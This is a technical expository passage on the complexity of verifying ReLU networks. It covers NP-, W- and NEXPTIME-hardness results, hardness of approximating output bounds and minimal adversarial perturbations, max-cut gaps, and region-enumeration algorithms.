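The network has to keep the value of the stacked F_ε until the end, which requires a fourth neuron in every clause layer. This proves NP-completeness at width 4 when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. The approximation result also extends to this setting, but the counting and majority results do not, because the filter sends several inputs to the same code and one satisfying assignment can therefore produce several zeros.

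| Width | Only valid codes as inputs | All inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verifying networks of width 2 is NP-hard. A network of width 3 has no spare neuron to hold the value of the stacked F_ε. Using that value as the starting value of p would save a neuron, but the construction then gives wrong answers on some inputs near the steep lines.

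All of this assumes exact arithmetic. A standard single-precision number has 24 significant bits, enough for twelve base-4 digits, so it could hold an assignment to at most twelve variables.

### Running a narrow network repeatedly

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues use the same digits to simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. Their network maps four numbers to four numbers and runs repeatedly on its own output, as a neural controller does when it acts on a system over many time steps.

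The first number stores the tape to the left of the head, the second stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2025) had already used three neurons per layer to carry out one step of a Turing machine on valid codes.

Convex starting regions again contain mostly invalid codes, and here a small ε can't solve the problem. Moving the head multiplies a number by 4, so k steps can magnify an error by 4ᵏ, and one fixed network has to work for exponentially many steps or more. The simulation therefore has to be exact. The fourth number is a flag that starts at 0. Before each step, the network computes an error that is 0 only if the next digit on each side of the head is 1 or 3 and the machine's state is valid, and raises the flag to this error if the flag is lower.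 If the left tape is 1/8, or 0.02 in base 4, the flag rises to ½ in the first round. The flag can never fall, and the target region requires it to be 0. Invalid digits that the head never reaches don't raise the flag, but they don't affect the run either.

The number of rounds now corresponds to the machine's running time, which explains the three results from the first section:

- **Limit in unary.** The machine has polynomially many steps to check a certificate on its tape, so the problem is NP-complete.
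- **Limit in binary.** The machine has exponentially many steps, and the digits of the starting point can hold an exponentially long certificate. This makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete. For a Turing machine with a fixed input there is no certificate to guess, and the problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.
- **No limit.** The question includes the halting problem, so it is undecidable even if the starting region is a single point.

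Bazille and colleagues had left open the complexity for their piecewise linear maps when the limit on the number of rounds is written in binary. When the limit is written in unary, stacking one copy of the network per round gives an ordinary feedforward network of polynomial depth. This gives a second proof that the problem is NP-complete at width 4, although it uses four inputs instead of one.

The simulation depends on layers that stretch distances. Bournez and colleagues point out that a network that never increases the distance between two points can't expose later digits this way. They expect that verifying such networks is neither NEXPTIME-hard nor undecidable, but they have not proved it.

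They also extend the NP-completeness result to smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh, at width 6 and with an error margin δ. The answer must be yes if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the target region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between.

Four of the six neurons hold the four numbers, using a technique of Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*. A smooth activation ρ is almost straight near a point a where its slope ρ′(a) is not zero, so for small h

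(ρ(a + ht) − ρ(a)) / (hρ′(a)) ≈ t

and one neuron can pass on a number almost unchanged. The other two neurons approximate a ReLU. The result covers a single run of the network and repeated runs with a unary limit. With a binary limit, the approximation error would have to be doubly exponentially small, and it is open whether the problem becomes NEXPTIME-hard.

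## Approximating output bounds and the smallest adversarial change

Many verifiers never compute the exact maximum of an output. They compute an upper bound, and if the bound lies below the safety threshold, the network is safe. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, describe a typical method called Fast-Lin. Suppose the argument s of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

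u/(u − l) · s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u/(u − l) · (s − l)

With lines in place of ReLUs, the output lies between two affine functions, which are easy to maximise and minimise over a box.

In the two-ReLU network from the first section, y = h₁ − 2h₂ on the unit square, the argument of h₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and that of h₂ from −1 to 2. The upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂ give

y ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − (4/3)(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

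The right-hand side reaches 11/6 at (0, 0), while the true maximum of y is ½. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the true property y ≤ 0.6.

Since the exact maximum is NP-hard to compute, a fast method has to be loose on some networks. How loose depends on how we measure the error. Let M be the maximum output over the allowed inputs. A method could guarantee one of the following:

- a bound U with M ≤ U ≤ αM, for some factor α
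- a bound U with M ≤ U ≤ M + δ, for some additive error δ
- a radius r with r ≤ r₀ ≤ αr, where r₀ is the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's decision

### No factor for the maximum

A ReLU network without biases outputs 0 at the origin, so its maximum output M is at least 0 if the origin is an allowed input. The condition M ≤ U ≤ αM then makes U zero when M is zero and positive when M is positive. An algorithm that guarantees any factor α, even one that grows exponentially with the network's size, can therefore be used to determine whether the network has a positive output.

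Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer and no biases. Approximating the maximum output within any factor is therefore NP-hard, and it is also W-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs. Restricting the inputs to a smaller box around the origin does not make the problem easier. Multiplying the input of a bias-free network by λ > 0 multiplies its output by λ, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every such box.

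The delicate step in the proof is getting rid of the biases. The usual trick adds an input t and replaces each bias b with bt. At t = 1 the network is unchanged, and at other positive values of t it is a scaled copy. But negative values of t could produce positive outputs that the original network didn't have. Froese and colleagues avoid this by building their network from spikes such as

ReLU(8x + 1) − ReLU(16x) + ReLU(8x − 1)

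which rises from 0 at x = −⅛ to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = ⅛. With the extra input, the spike becomes

ReLU(8x + t) − ReLU(16x) + ReLU(8x − t)

Changing the signs of both x and t turns each ReLU(s) into ReLU(−s), which is smaller by s. Over the spike, these differences add up to (8x + t) − 16x + (8x − t) = 0. The spike therefore has the same value at (x, t) and (−x, −t), so negative t gives it no new values. The output bias becomes b|t|, which takes two more ReLUs to compute.

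This theorem limits verifiers less than it seems to, because an approximation factor measures error relative to an output of 0, which has no special role in verification. Suppose M is 0.000001 and U is 1, so U is a million times M. Adding 100 to every output and to the safety threshold doesn't change the verification question, but U is then only about 1 per cent larger than M.

### The smallest adversarial change

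An approximation factor makes more sense for the smallest adversarial change than for output bounds, because distances have a natural zero. Let F be the output for a rival class minus the output for the correct class, so that F ≤ 0 at the original input. The smallest adversarial change r₀ is the distance from the original input to the nearest inputs with F > 0. Weng and colleagues measure this distance in the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates r₀ within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. Here n is the total number of neurons, and o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows.

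They reduce from set cover. An instance has q elements and d sets, and the task is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element. Approximating that number within (1 − o(1)) ln q was already known to be NP-hard. The network has one input uⱼ per set, and every input starts at 0. The first layer computes

tⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ − 1 + 1/d) − ReLU(1/d − uⱼ)

The value tⱼ is −1/d at uⱼ = 0, rises to 0 at uⱼ = 1/d, stays at 0 until uⱼ = 1 − 1/d, and then rises to 1/d at uⱼ = 1. For each element i, the network computes vᵢ, the maximum of tⱼ over the sets that contain i. Its output F is the minimum of the vᵢ.

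At the start, F is −1/d. To make F positive, an attacker has to push uⱼ above 1 − 1/d for at least one set containing each element, so these sets form a cover. If the smallest cover has c sets, then r₀ is c(1 − 1/d), and a good approximation of r₀ would give a good approximation of c.

The flat stretch of tⱼ rules out fractional covers, which linear programming could find in polynomial time. If the elements are 1, 2, 3 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, then half of each set covers every element once. But the input (½, ½, ½) gives tⱼ = 0 for every set, so F is 0 and the decision doesn't change. To change it, an attacker has to raise two of the inputs past ⅔.

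The proof doesn't quite match the theorem. The reduction gives ln q, where q is the number of elements, but the theorem uses ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The network has more neurons than elements because the maxima and minima require additional ReLUs. The proof as written therefore gives a constant times ln n, and the constant may be below 1.

Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Weng and colleagues also show that no algorithm can reach this factor in time 2^(o(nᶜ)), for some fixed c between 0 and 1. They don't give a value for c, so it could be very small.

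The newer theorem about bias-free networks implies something much stronger, for every common norm. This is an inference, since Froese and colleagues don't discuss smallest changes. Let f be one of their bias-free networks, let β be a tiny positive number, and add one input z:

F(x, z) = f(x) − β + ReLU(z − ½)

At the origin, F = −β. If f is never positive, F can only become positive when z exceeds ½, so r₀ is at least ½. If f is positive somewhere, the construction guarantees a point x* with f(x*) = 1 whose coordinates are only polynomially large. Scaling x* by 2β gives f(2βx*) = 2β, which is more than β, so r₀ is at most 2β times the length of x*. Since β can be as small as 2⁻ᴺ and still have a short encoding, r₀ can differ between the two cases by an exponentially large factor. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate r₀ within any constant factor in the ℓ₁,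 ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ norm, even for networks with one hidden layer.

These instances are more artificial than those of Weng and colleagues because the original input is almost exactly on the decision boundary. In the set-cover network, the output starts 1/d below the boundary.

Weng and colleagues measured how loose Fast-Lin's bounds are on trained networks, which neither result predicts. On small networks, where Reluplex could compute r₀ exactly, r₀ was two to three times the certified radius. For larger classifiers of handwritten digits, with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, they could only compare the certified radius with the smallest adversarial change that an attack found, measured by the largest change in any pixel. On average, that change was about 4 times the certified radius for networks with two layers (counting the output layer), 7 times for three layers and 16 times for four. The true r₀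 lies between the two, so these ratios reflect both the looseness of the bound and the weakness of the attack.

### Four ReLUs per clause

Additive errors depend on the scale of the weights, because multiplying all output weights by 100 also multiplies the error by 100. A useful hardness result therefore has to limit the weights and compare the error with the size of the network.

The one-layer reduction by Sälzer and Lange isn't well suited to this, because its maximum can lie at inputs that don't correspond to any assignment. In the earlier one-variable example, the inputs 0 and 1 both fall short of the target by 1, but the maximum falls short by only ⅓. Soltanalian uses a different encoding, which has no such gap. A clause with literal values a, b and c contributes

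⅔[ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c − 1)/3)

and the output is the sum over all m clauses. All weights lie between −1 and 1. When the inputs are 0 or 1, every true clause contributes the same amount:

| True literals in the clause | First three ReLUs, weighted | Fourth ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

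An assignment that makes u clauses false therefore gives the output (m − u)/3.

Fractional inputs can't do better. Let D be the sum of the distances from a, b and c to the nearer of 0 and 1. For any value a between 0 and 1, ⅔ReLU(a − ½) equals a third of a minus its distance, so the contribution of the clause simplifies to

(min(a + b + c, 1) − D)/3

Rounding every input to the nearer endpoint, with ½ going to 1, never lowers the contribution of any clause. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes ⅓, the most any clause can contribute. If it is false after rounding, all three literal values moved down to 0, so a + b + c equaled D before rounding. The clause therefore contributed at most 0 before rounding, and it contributes exactly 0 afterwards. The maximum is thus exactly (m − u*)/3, where u* is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false.

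The eight clauses with all sign patterns on three variables make a good test. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the network's maximum output is 7/3. Replacing X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ with a second copy of one of the others gives a satisfiable formula of the same size. All eight clauses are then true at (0, 0, 0), and the maximum is 8/3. The point (½, ½, ½), which satisfied every clause in the faulty reduction by Katz and colleagues, gives an output of −4/3 in both networks. Soltanalian also compared the predicted maximum with exact solver results for 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs, and they agreed up to rounding error.

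Håstad's theorem says that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than ⅞ of the clauses. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and barely above 7m/24 in the second, a difference of almost m/24. With four ReLUs per clause, this comes to about 0.0104 per ReLU. It is therefore NP-hard to bound the maximum of a one-layer network with weights between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 times its number of ReLUs. (Bournez and colleagues carry a gap of the same origin over to networks four neurons wide.)

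For this family of networks, m/3 is an upper bound on the maximum that depends only on the number of clauses. A random assignment satisfies a clause on three different variables with probability ⅞, so the maximum is always at least 7m/24, and the bound is never off by more than m/24. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error smaller than m/24 by a constant fraction.

### Why noise doesn't close the gap

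Soltanalian's theorem about noisy weights, described in the first section, relies on this proportional gap. The maximum output is (m − u*)/3. Since u* is either 0 or at least m/10, this maximum is either m/3 or at most 3m/10. The safety threshold is halfway between these values, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. The noise can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least this margin at some input.

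To bound that movement, suppose a single parameter changes by Δ. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the model clips noisy parameters to the range from −2 to 2.

- If the parameter is a hidden neuron's bias or one of its incoming weights, the neuron's argument changes by at most Δ. The ReLU doesn't enlarge the change and the output weight at most doubles it, so the output moves by at most 2Δ.
- If it is an output weight, the output moves by Δ times the neuron's value, which is at most ½ for the first three ReLUs of a clause and at most ⅔ for the fourth.

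Each clause has at most 14 parameters, and their effects add up to at most 133/6, or about 22. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ has an average absolute value of about 0.0004. The total effect of the noise is therefore at most about 0.009m on average, compared with a margin of about 0.017m. Random fluctuations around this average grow only like √m, so in large networks they almost never exceed the rest of the margin.

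If only one clause had to fail, the margin would stay at ⅙ while the combined noise grew with the network. Soltanalian illustrates this by joining copies of the eight-clause network, each with its own inputs. The bound above guarantees the right answer half the time at a noise level of about 0.0011 when every copy is unsatisfiable, whether there is one copy or 128. That level drops to 0.0000085 if only one of the 128 copies is unsatisfiable.

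The gap can probably tolerate far more noise than the theorem specifies, because the proof assumes that all parameters push the output in the same direction. When Soltanalian maximised the noisy copies exactly, at a noise level of 0.042, the noise left the answer unchanged about 70 per cent of the time for one copy and 99 per cent for 128. This tests only the gap, because separate copies are easy to verify one by one and so aren't hard instances.

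The theorem doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. The noise is also a poor model of training, which changes weights in a coordinated way rather than by independent amounts of a fixed size.

### Maximum cuts and the Unique Games Conjecture

Soltanalian mentions another network with a built-in gap. The network takes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex of a graph and adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Each edge needs two ReLUs, since |xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ). The sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every input is 0 or 1. At a corner, the sum is the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and the vertices at 1. The network's maximum output is therefore the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices when every vertex is in one group or the other.

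For these networks, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation within a constant factor. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm replaces each vertex with a unit vector and maximises the sum of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all edges, where θ is the angle between the vectors at the two ends of an edge. This is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that algorithms can solve efficiently to any desired accuracy. Assigning one vector to every vertex on one side of a cut and the opposite vector to every vertex on the other makes the sum equal to the size of the cut, so the maximum sum is an upper bound on the maximum cut.

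A cycle with five vertices has a maximum cut of 4. The best arrangement puts neighbouring vectors 144° apart, so each edge contributes about 0.905 and the bound is about 4.52. The algorithm turns the vectors back into a cut by splitting them with a random plane through the origin, which separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/180°. Each edge of the cycle is therefore cut with probability 0.8, which gives 4 of the 5 edges on average. For any angle, the probability is at least about 0.8786 times the edge's contribution, and the ratio is lowest at about 134°. The bound is therefore always at most 1/0.8786, or about 1.138, times the true maximum.

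Until October 2026, whether a fast algorithm could do better depended on a conjecture. *MAX BISECTION might be harder to approximate than MAX CUT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still describes 0.8786 as the best possible constant if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. Without the conjecture, NP-hardness was known only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, as of August 2026, according to *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For the network, this excluded factors below 17/16 = 1.0625 and left those between 1.0625 and 1.138 open.

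In a unique game, each variable takes one of finitely many values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other, as in x − y = 3 modulo 7. If all constraints can hold together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, for every ε > 0 and a large enough set of values, it is NP-hard to tell almost solvable games, in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) calls this conjecture an iconic question of complexity theory.

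OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that it comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. He also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI has proved optimal NP-hardness for maximum cut and for all constraint satisfaction problems directly, without relying on the conjecture.

None of these sources discusses verification, but their results apply directly to the cut network because its maximum output is the maximum cut. Bounding that maximum within any constant factor below 1.138 is now known to be NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better constant factor on this family than the Goemans–Williamson bound.

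The conjecture also strengthens the additive result. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell had used it to derive the threshold for maximum cut, and their hard graphs correspond to the worst angle of 134°. If the conjecture holds, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a cut that contains about 84 per cent of the edges from graphs in which no cut contains much more than 74 per cent. With two ReLUs per edge, this rules out a guaranteed error of 0.05 per ReLU, five times the figure from 3-SAT.

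The optimal factor can still change with the input specification. Suppose we add one linear equation, requiring the inputs to sum to half the number of vertices. If the number of vertices is even, the corners of the new region are still points with coordinates 0 and 1, so the maximum becomes the largest cut that splits the vertices evenly. Brakensiek and colleagues suspect that this problem is harder to approximate than maximum cut.

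The proof does not change the other bounds in this section, since none of them relied on the conjecture. The results on the maximum and the smallest adversarial change assume only P ≠ NP, except for the running-time bound, which assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

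## How hardness depends on input dimension and depth

The NP-hardness proofs so far use either many inputs or many layers. If the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers k are both constant, an algorithm can check any linear specification of a ReLU network in polynomial time. The degree of the polynomial grows with both d and k, and there is strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

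### Splitting the input space into regions

In a network with n ReLUs in each hidden layer, a first-layer ReLU with argument a·x + b switches between inactive and active at the hyperplane a·x + b = 0, which is a line when the input dimension d is 2. The n first-layer hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. No first-layer ReLU switches within a region, so each first-layer output is an affine function of the input there.

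In a region where the first layer is affine, the inputs to the second-layer ReLUs are affine too. These ReLUs switch between active and inactive along n further hyperplanes, which cut the region into smaller pieces. The first layer computes a different affine function in a neighbouring region, so the second-layer hyperplanes lie elsewhere there. After k rounds of cutting, the whole network is affine on every piece.

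The algorithm stores each piece's affine function and the inequalities that define the piece. To answer a safety question, it solves one linear program per piece for each inequality that the outputs must satisfy. Each linear program finds the worst violation among the allowed inputs in that piece. The four-row table for the two-ReLU network in the first section shows this algorithm carried out by hand, with two lines and four regions.

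In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For constant d, this sum grows like nᵈ. Each layer can multiply the number of pieces by this amount, so Froese and colleagues bound the total running time by n^(kd) times a polynomial in N. Here are the numbers for n = 100:

| Inputs d | Hidden layers k | n^(kd) | Most pieces, by the exact sum | Time at a million linear programs per second |
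|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10⁴ | 5,051 | 5 milliseconds |
| 2 | 3 | 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 36 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 7 months |
| 10 | 3 | 10⁶⁰ | 7 × 10³⁹ | 2 × 10²⁶ years |

Trying every activation pattern would take about 10³⁰ linear programs for one hidden layer and 10⁹⁰ for three, regardless of the number of inputs. Enumerating regions takes far fewer for a controller with two or three inputs, but it is useless for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs.

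Froese and colleagues justify studying small d by citing the common assumption that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface. That assumption helps a verifier only if the specification restricts the inputs to such a surface. A box around an image does not, because it has as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

### Getting the dimension out of the exponent

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d if an algorithm solves it in time f(d) · Nᶜ, where f can be any function and the exponent c doesn't depend on d. If the exponent may grow with d, as in Nᵈ, the problem belongs to the larger class XP. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, the expression 2ᵈ · N is about a million, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰. The enumeration algorithm puts verification in XP for the parameter kd.

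Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, found an algorithm that decides in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two inputs to the same output. They also proved that positivity, the question of whether a network ever has a positive output, is NP-hard for one hidden layer. Their proof uses the cut network from the previous section, with positive and negative edge weights. That network has one input per vertex, so the proof left open whether positivity is FPT in d, and the algorithm for single layers gave some reason to hope that it was.

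Clique is the standard example of a problem that is probably not FPT. The problem is to decide whether a graph contains a clique of q nodes, meaning q nodes that are all joined to one another. In a graph with |V| nodes, brute force tries about |V|^q sets, and the known improvements still have an exponent proportional to q.

The W-hierarchy ranks such problems using Boolean circuits. The underlying question is whether a given circuit outputs true on some input with exactly q ones, for a given number q. A gate is large if it has more than two inputs. W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this question for constant-depth circuits in which every path from an input to the output passes through at most t large gates. The reductions may take FPT time, but the new parameter must depend only on the old one.

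Clique is in W[1]. The circuit has one input per node, a small gate for each pair of nodes that aren't joined, which checks that the two aren't both chosen, and one large AND gate on top. Dominating Set asks for q nodes such that every other node has a neighbour among them. It needs a large OR gate for every node below the large AND gate, so it is in W[2]. Both problems are complete for their classes. The classes form a chain

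FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP

where W[P] allows arbitrary circuits. Theorists have proved that FPT and XP differ, so at least one of the inclusions is strict, and most believe that all of them are.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a more precise statement about Clique. A reduction from 3-SAT splits the formula's m clauses into q equal groups. For each group, it creates one node for every assignment to the group's variables that satisfies all its clauses. Since a clause rules out one of the eight assignments to its variables, a group has at most 7^(m/q) nodes. The reduction joins two nodes from different groups if their assignments agree on all shared variables. A clique with one node from each group gives an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

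The graph has at most q · 7^(m/q) nodes. An algorithm that found such cliques in time |V|^(o(q)) could therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(m)), which contradicts the hypothesis. (The hypothesis is stated in terms of the number of variables rather than clauses, but a standard lemma shows that it implies the same bound for clauses.) The version of the problem that requires one node from each group is called Multicolored Clique, with the groups as colours.

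### From coloured cliques to one hidden layer

A reduction that transfers this hardness to networks has to keep the number of inputs close to q, however large the graph is. Froese and colleagues use one input x_c for each colour c. They assign every node a positive integer, and setting x_c to the integer of a node of colour c selects that node.

The network adds up two kinds of functions, all with values between 0 and 1:

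- For each colour c, a penalty function of x_c equals 1 at the number of every node of that colour. It falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛ and stays 0 everywhere else, so an input that selects no node loses a point.
- For each pair of colours b and c, an edge function of x_b + x_c equals 1 when this sum is the sum of two joined nodes with those colours. It falls to 0 at a distance of ¼.

Both consist of spikes like the one in the previous section, each made from three ReLUs. With q colours and q(q − 1)/2 pairs of colours, the output is at most q + q(q − 1)/2.

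Each edge function depends only on the sum of two inputs, because a ReLU in the first layer can only test a linear combination of them. The nodes are therefore numbered with elements of a Sidon set, a set of positive integers in which all sums of two elements are different. If they were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with nodes 1 and 2 red and nodes 3 and 4 green, an edge between 1 and 4 would also count as an edge between 2 and 3, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Starting from 1 and always adding the smallest number that creates no repeated sum gives the Sidon set 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. These numbers grow no faster than the cube of their position, so they stay short in binary.

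For example, take a graph with three colours, where nodes 1 and 2 are red, 4 and 8 are green, and 13 and 21 are blue. Its edges are 1–8, 1–13, 8–13, 2–4 and 2–21. For this graph of six nodes and five edges, the network has 33 ReLUs, and its output can't exceed 3 + 3 = 6.

| Input | Penalty functions | Sums of pairs | Edge functions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 13) | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 14, 21 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
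| (2, 4, 21) | 1, 1, 1 | 6, 23, 25 | 1, 1, 0 | 5 |
| (1½, 8, 13) | 0, 1, 1 | 9½, 14½, 21 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

The first input selects a clique. The second fails because 4 and 21 are not joined.

A multicoloured clique always gives the maximum q + q(q − 1)/2. For the converse, suppose some input gives an output greater than this maximum minus 1. Every penalty and edge function must then be positive, because a single zero would put the output at least 1 below the maximum. Each x_c is therefore within ⅛ of the number assigned to exactly one node, and each x_b + x_c is within ¼ of the sum of the two selected nodes' numbers. Since the edge function is positive, x_b + x_c is also within ¼ of the sum for some edge. Two different integers can't both be within ¼ of the same number, so the two sums are equal, and in a Sidon set equal sums come from the same two nodes. The selected nodes are therefore all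 joined to each other.

So the maximum is q + q(q − 1)/2 if a clique exists and at least 1 lower otherwise. Adding an output bias of 1 − q − q(q − 1)/2 makes the maximum 1 if a clique exists and at most 0 otherwise. The trick from the previous section then removes all biases by adding one input, so d = q + 1. Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard in d, even for one hidden layer without biases. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves it in time ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) for any function ρ.

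The problem remains hard even when the weights are small and sparse, since each ReLU in this network has at most three non-zero incoming weights and all weights are at most polynomially large.

### A level of the hierarchy for each hidden layer

The ICLR 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues proves W[1]-hardness for one hidden layer. The extended version of September 2026 proves that positivity is W[k]-hard in the input dimension d for every constant number k of hidden layers. The same holds for finding the maximum output over a box, exactly or within any factor.

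The proof for k ≥ 2 is simpler than the one for k = 1, because a network with more than one hidden layer can evaluate a Boolean formula directly. For k = 2, the starting point is a formula without negations, such as

(z₁ ∨ z₂) ∧ (z₂ ∨ z₃) ∧ (z₃ ∨ z₄)

and the question is whether setting q variables to true can satisfy it. This problem is W[2]-hard in q. The network again has q inputs, and each input names one variable to set to true.

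The first hidden layer has a spike for each pair of an input and a variable, which equals 1 when the input equals the variable's index. For each clause, the second hidden layer computes min(T, 1) as ReLU(T) − ReLU(T − 1), where T is the sum of the spikes for the clause's variables. The output is the sum of the clause values, minus the number of clauses, plus 1. With q = 2, the input (2, 3) satisfies all three clauses, so the output is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The input (1, 4) satisfies all but the middle clause, so the output is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

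With more hidden layers, a network can encode formulas that alternate more often between ANDs and ORs, and those formulas correspond to higher levels of the W-hierarchy. For odd k ≥ 3, the suitable formulas have only negated variables, so setting fewer variables to true makes them easier to satisfy. The network therefore has to check that its inputs represent q different variables. It does this with terms of the form min(1, |x_b − x_c|), which are 0 when two inputs represent the same variable.

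It is an open question whether positivity with k hidden layers is complete for W[k]. If it is, and if the levels of the W-hierarchy differ, no FPT algorithm can convert every network with k hidden layers into an equivalent one with k − 1.

Even for one hidden layer, the best known upper bound is W[P]. Problems in W[P] have certificates of length f(d) · log N, so an activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU, is too long. A shorter certificate names the hyperplanes that define d + 1 suitable corners of a region. Each corner is the intersection of d hyperplanes, so this takes about d² log n bits. The corners determine a point inside the region, from which a verifier can compute which ReLUs are on. Adding a very large box handles regions that extend to infinity. With two hidden layers, nobody knows whether positivity is even in W[P].

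### One input and many layers

These results treat the depth k as a constant. If k can grow with the instance, positivity is NP-hard even for d = 1, as it is for the four-neuron networks of Bournez and colleagues. An algorithm with running time N^(f(d)) for networks of any depth would therefore imply P = NP.

Froese and colleagues also take k as the parameter and keep d = 1. They pack the q variable numbers into the digits of a single input. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and q = 3. The input 472 then means that variables 4, 7 and 2 are true. For each a from 1 to 9, the first hidden layer computes a steep step

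ReLU(2(x − 100a) + 1) − ReLU(2(x − 100a))

which rises from 0 to 1 between 100a − ½ and 100a. For x = 472, four of the nine steps equal 1, so their sum is the first digit. The second layer does the same with 472 − 400 = 72 and steps at multiples of 10, and the third layer finds the last digit. The remaining layers evaluate the formula as before.

Inputs that aren't whole numbers can produce false digits. For example, 399.75 is halfway up the step at 400, so its first digit comes out as 3½. Unlike the narrow networks, this network needs no filter for such inputs. If q variables can't satisfy the formula, the part that evaluates it never outputs a positive number, whatever real numbers the digit layers pass to it.

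A formula at level t of the hierarchy requires q + t hidden layers. Positivity with a single input is therefore W[t]-hard in k for every t, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm solves it in time ρ(k) · N^(o(k)). The layers are wide, with about two ReLUs per variable while the network extracts digits. This theorem therefore complements the one for width 4, where the depth grows with the whole formula.

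The digits can be split among d inputs, so that each carries about q/d of them, and about q/d + t hidden layers are then enough. If d is about √q, the depth k is also about √q, up to a constant factor. An algorithm with an exponent proportional to k + d would then solve the formula problem in time n^(O(√q)), which the hypothesis also rules out. The product kd in the enumeration algorithm's exponent is therefore unavoidable in general.

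In this sense enumeration is essentially optimal, but the lower bounds hold only up to a constant factor in the exponent. Froese and colleagues leave open whether time n^(cd) is possible for some c < 1. Their clique reduction can't rule out c = ½, because a graph with many edges produces a network with about |V|² ReLUs, and trying every choice of one node from each of the q colours takes only |V|^q steps, or about n^(q/2). For n = 100 and d = 10, c = ½ would reduce the number of steps from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰.

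### Networks as zonotopes

Positivity for one hidden layer can be restated geometrically, using zonotopes. A zonotope is a sum of line segments. If the segments run from 0 to the generators w₁, …, w_m, the zonotope consists of all points λ₁w₁ + … + λ_m w_m with every λᵢ between 0 and 1. Its reach in direction x is defined as the largest value of z · x over its points z. For a single segment from 0 to w, the largest value occurs at an endpoint, so the reach is max(0, w · x), which is ReLU(w · x). The reach of a sum of segments is the sum of their reaches.

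In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, each ReLU can be rescaled so that its output weight is 1 or −1. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope whose generators are the weight vectors of the ReLUs with output weight 1, and let Z⁻ be the corresponding zonotope for the ReLUs with output weight −1. The network's output at x is the reach of Z⁺ minus the reach of Z⁻.

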